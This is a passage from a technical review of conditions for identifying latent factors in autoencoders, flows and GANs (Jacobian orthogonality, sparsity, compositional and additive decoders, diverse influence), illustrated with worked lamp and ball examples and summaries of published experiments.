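The scores fell on both data sets with a flow posterior, which can match the prior more closely. If independence were the main cause of disentanglement, the scores should have risen.

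Swapping the diagonal Gaussian posterior for a flow posterior changes more than orthogonality, although Simon and colleagues say that it isolates orthogonality's effect. A diagonal Gaussian posterior favours decoders that are nearly linear across its width, because a strongly curved decoder gives a non-Gaussian posterior. A flow posterior can fit such a decoder, so the swap removes this pressure too. The swap also adds parameters to the encoder, and at the same β the model may store a different amount of information in its latents or use a different number of coordinates. Measuring the angles between the Jacobian columns in both models would show whether the scores fell because the columns became less orthogonal.

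The earlier comparisons by Rolínek and colleagues and by Allen are cleaner tests, because a full-covariance posterior is still Gaussian and adds only correlations. Together with their results, the flow experiment is good evidence that preventing posterior correlations causes much of the disentanglement in VAEs, though it cannot show how much.

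## Conditions other than orthogonality: sparse, disjoint and varied influence, 2021 to 2026

As the earlier lamp example showed, whether two Jacobian columns are orthogonal depends on the units in which we record the data. Suppose now that the two lamps produce six readings. Two light meters respond only to lamp 1 and two respond only to lamp 2. Between them in the list are a meter that records the sum of the two brightnesses and one that records the difference. The columns of the Jacobian are

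(1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, 1),

and their dot product is zero. If we record the difference in units half as large, its entries become 2 and −2, the dot product becomes −3, and the columns meet at about 115 degrees. If the brightnesses are Gaussian with equal variance, the linear decoder with orthogonal columns that fits the new data is now a spurious one. One of its coordinates brightens both lamps together, and the other brightens lamp 1 while dimming lamp 2.

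Changing the units does not affect which entries are zero. The true decoder has eight non-zero entries in either case, and the spurious one has ten. Any column that mixes the two lamps has at least five non-zero entries, because the sum and the difference cannot both be zero.

Counting zeros also has a weakness, because the count depends on how we represent the measurements. If we replace the first and last readings by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, every dot product stays the same but two zeros disappear. A sparse Jacobian, one with many zeros, is therefore a sensible assumption only if the individual measurements are meaningful, as pixels are.

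Orthogonality also excludes factors that act in overlapping directions, such as the horizontal and vertical positions of a tilted ellipse. Since 2021, researchers have studied conditions that allow some of this overlap or do not depend on units.

### An L1 penalty on the Jacobian

The noise model in a VAE determines how much each pixel counts, so changing it can change which directions the VAE treats as perpendicular. Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization*, restate Kumar and Poole's approximation of the VAE objective for a general noise model. Each row of the decoder Jacobian corresponds to a pixel and is weighted by the curvature of that pixel's log-likelihood. With Gaussian noise, all pixels have equal weight. With a Bernoulli model and accurate reconstruction, a pixel of brightness p has weight 1/(p(1 − p)), which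 is 4 for mid-grey and about 100 for a brightness of 0.99.

Rhodes and Lee mainly address the case of equal singular values, where a VAE can freely rotate the corresponding coordinates. They add γ‖J‖₁ to the loss of a β-VAE, where ‖J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Rotating the latent space can change this norm, but not the sum of the squared entries. In the original units of the lamp example, both columns of the Jacobian have length 2, so the VAE loss does not favour any orientation. The L1 norm is 8 for the true decoder and 8.5 after a 45-degree rotation, so the added penalty favours the true decoder.

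The L1 norm is easier to optimise than the number of non-zero entries, but it depends on units. After the change of units, the norm is 10 for the true decoder and 9.9 for the spurious one.

To test the method, Rhodes and Lee generated images of three identical black dots on a white background. Because the dots were identical, coordinates that each moved a single dot would have equal singular values. The β-VAE's Jacobian columns mixed the movements of different dots, while the penalised model's columns mostly moved one dot each. On small patches of natural photographs, the penalised model's columns affected small regions, like the components that linear ICA finds, whereas the β-VAE's columns affected the whole patch.

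They also computed MIG within small regions of the factor space. The penalised model scored significantly higher than the β-VAE when each factor could vary by only 1% of its range on either side of a central value, but their scores were indistinguishable over the full range. One latent coordinate could follow the first dot in one part of the latent space and the second dot in another. This is hard to avoid because the dots are identical, so swapping two of them gives the same image.

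For a single round dot, the penalty is also nearly the same for horizontal and vertical axes as for diagonal ones, because moving the dot in any direction changes its edge pixels by nearly the same total amount. Rhodes and Lee expect no benefit when the main factors affect the same part of the image, as in pictures of a single robot arm. Training their method with ten latent coordinates takes about 2.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes for the β-VAE. They give no identifiability theorem.

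### Structural sparsity

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proved an identifiability result for independent factors under a condition called structural sparsity. For every factor k, there must be a set of observed variables such that k is the only factor influencing all of them. In the lamp example, the two meters beside lamp 1 form such a set for lamp 1.

Their main theorem assumes as many observed variables as factors and a smooth, invertible decoder whose Jacobian varies enough from point to point. Among the decoders that fit the data, the one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries recovers the factors up to their order and a separate stretching of each. An entry counts as non-zero if it differs from zero anywhere in the latent space.

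The proof compares the true Jacobian J with the learned Jacobian JT, where T is the Jacobian of the map from learned coordinates to true factors. After a suitable reordering, the diagonal of T is non-zero. J varies enough to prevent systematic cancellation, so the learned Jacobian has a non-zero entry wherever J does. It has no others, because it is at least as sparse as J. Suppose that true factor j also depends on another learned coordinate k. Then coordinate k influences every observed variable that factor j influences. By structural sparsity, factor k does not influence at least one of those variables. The learned Jacobian therefore has a non-zero entry where J has a zero, which is a contradiction. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) uses the same step.

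Zheng and colleagues also show that sparsity can remove the rotation problem for linear decoders with Gaussian factors, because rotating the decoder leaves its matrix with fewer zeros.

In synthetic experiments, their model had the highest average MCC when the data satisfied structural sparsity, and its score stayed stable as the number of factors grew. These data also satisfied several other constraints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. The theorem concerns the decoder's Jacobian, but the penalty was the L1 norm of the encoder's Jacobian, and the inverse of a sparse matrix need not be sparse.

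They then trained a flow on images of triangles that varied in rotation, width, height and grey level, and found coordinates that appeared to control these four properties. But these images violate structural sparsity. Any pixel that width can change lies inside the triangle for some widths, and there grey level changes it too, so no set of pixels has width as its only common influence. Something else, perhaps the network or its training, probably helped to separate the factors.

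Moving objects cause a similar problem. If a sprite can appear anywhere in the frame, each of its factors influences every pixel for some position of the sprite. The Jacobian can then be sparse at every point even though no entry is zero at all points. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler example of failure, in which several microphones placed close together each record almost every animal in a safari park.

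### Disjoint pixels for separate objects

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) let the pattern of zeros in the decoder Jacobian change from image to image, and aim to recover objects instead of single factors. Each object has a slot, a group of latent coordinates describing properties such as position, size and colour. The decoder is compositional if, at every latent vector, each pixel responds to at most one slot. An object can move across the frame as long as no other object affects the same pixels at the same time.

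Columns from different slots are then never non-zero at the same pixel, which is equivalent to their staying orthogonal however we rescale the pixels.

A compositional decoder could still put two separate objects in one slot. To exclude this, Brady and colleagues require each object to be irreducible. However one divides its pixels into two sets S₁ and S₂, the corresponding rows of the Jacobian must satisfy

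rank(J for S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(J for S₁) + rank(J for S₂).

For a disc that can move in two directions, the left and right halves of the outline each determine both coordinates, so the decoder Jacobian has rank 2 for each half and for the whole outline. For an upright square, the vertical sides change only with horizontal movement and the horizontal sides only with vertical movement. The square would split into two "objects" if its corner pixels did not respond to both.

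The theorem applies when the true decoder is compositional and irreducible. Any invertible model with a compositional decoder and slots of the same size then recovers the slots, though their order is arbitrary and the coordinates within a slot may be mixed. The objects can be statistically dependent, as long as every combination of latent values is possible.

To see why, suppose two discs each have a two-dimensional slot, and one learned slot encodes the left half of both. Each half depends on both coordinates of its disc, so the learned slot would need four dimensions but has only two. If the other slot encoded some of this information, both slots would affect the same pixels.

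To measure violations, Brady and colleagues introduce the compositional contrast. For each pixel and each pair of slots, they multiply the lengths of the pixel's gradients with respect to the two slots, then add up the products. The contrast is zero exactly when the decoder is compositional. They trained 180 autoencoders on synthetic data with two, three or five slots. The autoencoders with both low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the slots well, including when the latents were correlated.

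They then examined three kinds of existing model on images with two to four sprites. Two of these, Slot Attention and MONet, are designed to separate objects. Models with lower error and lower contrast tended to recover the objects better, although training did not directly penalise the contrast. Each learned slot had 16 dimensions, far more than an object needed, and the models used some of the spare capacity to store information about other objects. The theorem excludes such spare capacity, so it only partly explains these results.

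### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, allow objects to share pixels if their contributions add up:

g(z) = g₁(z₁) + … + g_K(z_K),

where each z_k is a block of latent coordinates. For smooth decoders, this condition is weaker than disjoint pixels. It is equivalent to the absence of mixed second derivatives between blocks, so the theorem also provides the justification that the Hessian Penalty lacked.

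The proof is short when each block has one coordinate. Suppose that the learned decoder is also additive and reconstructs the data perfectly, and let v be the dictionary from its latents to the true ones. The learned decoder is then g₁(v₁) + … + g_K(v_K), and its mixed derivative with respect to two learned coordinates i and j must be zero:

0 = Σ_k [g_k′ ∂_i∂_j v_k + g_k″ (∂_i v_k)(∂_j v_k)].

If the vectors g₁′, …, g_K′ and g₁″, …, g_K″ are linearly independent, every coefficient must be zero. In particular, (∂_i v_k)(∂_j v_k) = 0, so each true factor depends on only one learned coordinate at any point. Lachapelle and colleagues call the independence condition sufficient nonlinearity. Linear decoders don't satisfy it because their second derivatives are all zero.

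This gives a local result. To make the match between coordinates the same everywhere, the theorem also assumes that the set of latent vectors in the training data is connected and that each g_k is invertible on its image. The factors can be dependent and some combinations can be missing, whereas the theorem of Brady and colleagues requires every combination to be possible.

Because the learned decoder is a sum, it can also render the missing combinations correctly. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with images of two coloured balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half of the frame, but the additive decoder could still generate such images, which an ordinary decoder could not. They also tested balls that moved in two dimensions, with each ball as a block. The scores below are percentages for how well the learned latents match the true ones,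 averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, training region | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Vertical movement, missing combinations | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Two-dimensional movement, independent balls | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Two-dimensional movement, dependent balls | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images accurately, so the improvement came from the additive structure. The researchers removed every image in which one ball covered part of the other, because an additive decoder cannot represent occlusion. The theorem allows any mixture within a block, so the two-dimensional test does not show that the model found horizontal and vertical axes.

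### An ordering of the conditions

Matthes and colleagues put these results into one framework. They define several ways in which blocks of factors can be independent in their effects:

- **Disjoint supports:** no pixel responds to two blocks at once.
- **Sparsity gap:** every set of latent axes that mixes blocks gives a Jacobian with more non-zero entries than the sparsest set that keeps them separate.
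- **Mutual non-inclusion:** for any two coordinates from different blocks, each affects some pixel that the other does not.
- **Higher-order separability:** mixed derivatives of some order n between blocks are zero. For n = 2, the decoder is additive.

Disjoint supports imply all the other conditions. A sparsity gap implies mutual non-inclusion if we describe each block with the axes that give the fewest non-zero entries.

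The lamp example has a sparsity gap, because the true columns have eight non-zero entries and any pair that mixes the lamps has at least nine. If we remove one of the meters beside each lamp, the columns become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, 1), with six non-zero entries. Their sum and difference, (1, 2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2, −1), also have six, so the sparsity gap disappears, although each lamp still affects a meter that the other does not. The theorem for mutual non-inclusion therefore also assumes that mixing coordinates never makes entries cancel, and that the learned Jacobian is at least as sparse as the true one. When each block has one coordinate, mutual non-inclusion is equivalent to the structural sparsity of Zheng and colleagues.

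For each condition, a theorem shows that whole blocks can be recovered without assuming statistical independence. As in the work of Brady and colleagues, the blocks must be irreducible, because a model could otherwise split one and recombine the pieces with parts of another. For separability of order n, the theorem also requires a nonlinearity condition like that of Lachapelle and colleagues.

Finding the sparsest Jacobian directly is intractable, so Matthes and colleagues tested the compositional contrast as a substitute. They generated data in which different slots affected some of the same observed variables. When the overlap was small, minimising the contrast and the reconstruction error usually recovered the slots, even though the true contrast was not zero. With more overlap, training was more likely to stop at a poor solution.

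### Diverse influence

All these conditions except higher-order separability require some zeros in the Jacobian. Nguyen and Fu (2025) object in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* that every observed variable may depend on every factor, and that exact orthogonality is also hard to justify. They instead consider the rows of the Jacobian. Row i is the gradient of observed variable i, a point in d-dimensional space whose coordinates measure how strongly each factor affects that variable.

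For two factors, the definition uses a diamond, |a|/w₁ + |b|/w₂ ≤ 1, that contains all these points and whose half-widths w₁ and w₂ may vary with z. The influences are sufficiently diverse if the polygon around the outermost points contains the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond, and touches the ellipse only where the ellipse touches the diamond. With more factors, the definition uses higher-dimensional versions of these shapes. In effect, each factor must dominate and increase some variables, and dominate and decrease others.

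Eight readings with gradients (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8), one for each choice of signs, satisfy the condition with w₁ = w₂ = 1, although the Jacobian contains no zeros. Adding eight more readings with gradient (0.5, 0.5) leaves the polygon unchanged but reduces the angle between the columns from 90 to about 65 degrees. The condition therefore allows dense and non-orthogonal Jacobians, but it depends on units. Doubling the scale of one of the added readings moves its gradient to (1, 1), far outside the diamond, and the condition fails.

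To find the factors, Nguyen and Fu train an autoencoder to reconstruct the data while maximising the average of log det(JᵀJ). They cap the L1 norm of each row of J at a constant, since otherwise the volume could grow without bound. In the example, rotating the latent space by 45 degrees increases the L1 norm of the row (0.8, 0.2) from 1 to 1.13. Scaling the Jacobian down to meet the cap then reduces the volume by 22%.

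According to their theorem, this method recovers the factors up to order and a separate stretching of each factor, without assuming independence. The proof first solves the problem separately at each latent vector, where the best solution divides column i by w_i. If w_i also depends on the other factors, stretching each coordinate separately cannot achieve this everywhere, for the same reason that stretching r and θ cannot make the polar decoder satisfy Allen's C2. The theorem does not exclude this case, so it probably needs an additional condition.

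In a synthetic test with five factors and 60 observed variables, the method predicted the true factors with an average R² of 0.87. An L1 penalty on the Jacobian gave 0.60, the IMA contrast 0.53 and an ordinary autoencoder 0.47. But the researchers had designed half of the variables so that each depended mainly on one factor, which favours their method. The method also needs many more variables than factors. With three factors, its R² fell from 0.90 with 40 variables to 0.64 with five, while the L1 penalty reached 0.78 with five.

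A simulation of gene expression was a fairer test, because Nguyen and Fu could not enforce their condition in it. Five proteins controlled 178 genes, switching some on and others off. Their method's MCC was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for the L1 penalty and 0.57 for the ordinary autoencoder. They have not yet found an efficient way to optimise the volume term.

### Orthogonality only between blocks

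*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* requires orthogonality only between content and style. Most of the other information it uses comes from having several domains. Content has the same distribution in every domain, while the distribution of style must differ enough between domains. Matching the data distribution in each domain is then enough to identify the content without orthogonality, which is needed to remove traces of content from the style.

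The theorem also covers approximate orthogonality. If the content and style directions can deviate from perpendicular by an angle ξ, content is still identified exactly, and the bound on how strongly the learned style responds to content is proportional to sin ξ. The bound also grows if content has a large effect on the data or if some learned style direction has a very small effect.

The researchers trained GANs on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, with pose as content and breed as style. Without the orthogonality penalty, changing the pose could turn a tiger into a leopard, but with it the animal stayed the same in the examples they show. Translating images between domains gave an FID of 7.1, compared with 10.5 for a method that assumes independent content and style. FID measures image quality, so the examples where the pose changes and the breed stays fixed are more direct evidence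 that the two are separated.

### Shadows, occlusion and colour in a photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a ball and a cup, and each can move and change colour. The table compares what the conditions would require.

| Condition | The ball's shadow falls on the cup | The cup hides part of the ball | The cup's colour and position are separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal columns | Holds only if the overlapping changes cancel | Holds only if the overlapping changes cancel | Holds on a plain background |
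| Disjoint supports | Fails | Fails at the shared border | Fails |
| Additive decoder | Fails without a transformation | Fails | Fails |
| Mutual non-inclusion | Usually holds | Usually holds | Fails |
| Sparsity gap | Holds if the overlap is small | Holds if the overlap is small | Fails |
| Diverse influence | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold |

A shadow multiplies the light that reaches a surface, so its effect is not additive. Taking the logarithm of every pixel turns the product into a sum, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that their theorem still applies after a known invertible transformation like this. This works only if the shadow's shape does not depend on the cup and no pixel is completely black. Mutual non-inclusion allows most shadows and reflections, but Matthes and colleagues point out that it fails if an object is visible only through its reflection.

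Colour is harder to identify under the conditions based on zeros in the Jacobian. Moving the cup changes the pixels along its edges, and changing its colour changes those pixels and the interior, so the pixels affected by movement are a subset of those affected by colour. Treating the whole cup as one block avoids the problem but leaves its colour and position mixed within the block.

Orthogonality can separate these two factors on a plain background, because the changes at the leading and trailing edges cancel in the dot product with a change of colour. The changes do not cancel for size and brightness, because enlarging a bright cup on a dark background brightens pixels all around its outline, as does making the cup brighter. Diverse influence can also fail for brightness. If increasing a factor brightens every pixel it affects, no pixel has the negative influence that the condition requires.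 A change from red to blue can satisfy it, because the red values fall while the blue values rise.

If the cup hides the ball completely, small movements of the ball change no pixels. The corresponding Jacobian columns are zero, the decoder is no longer invertible there, and none of these conditions can identify the ball's position.
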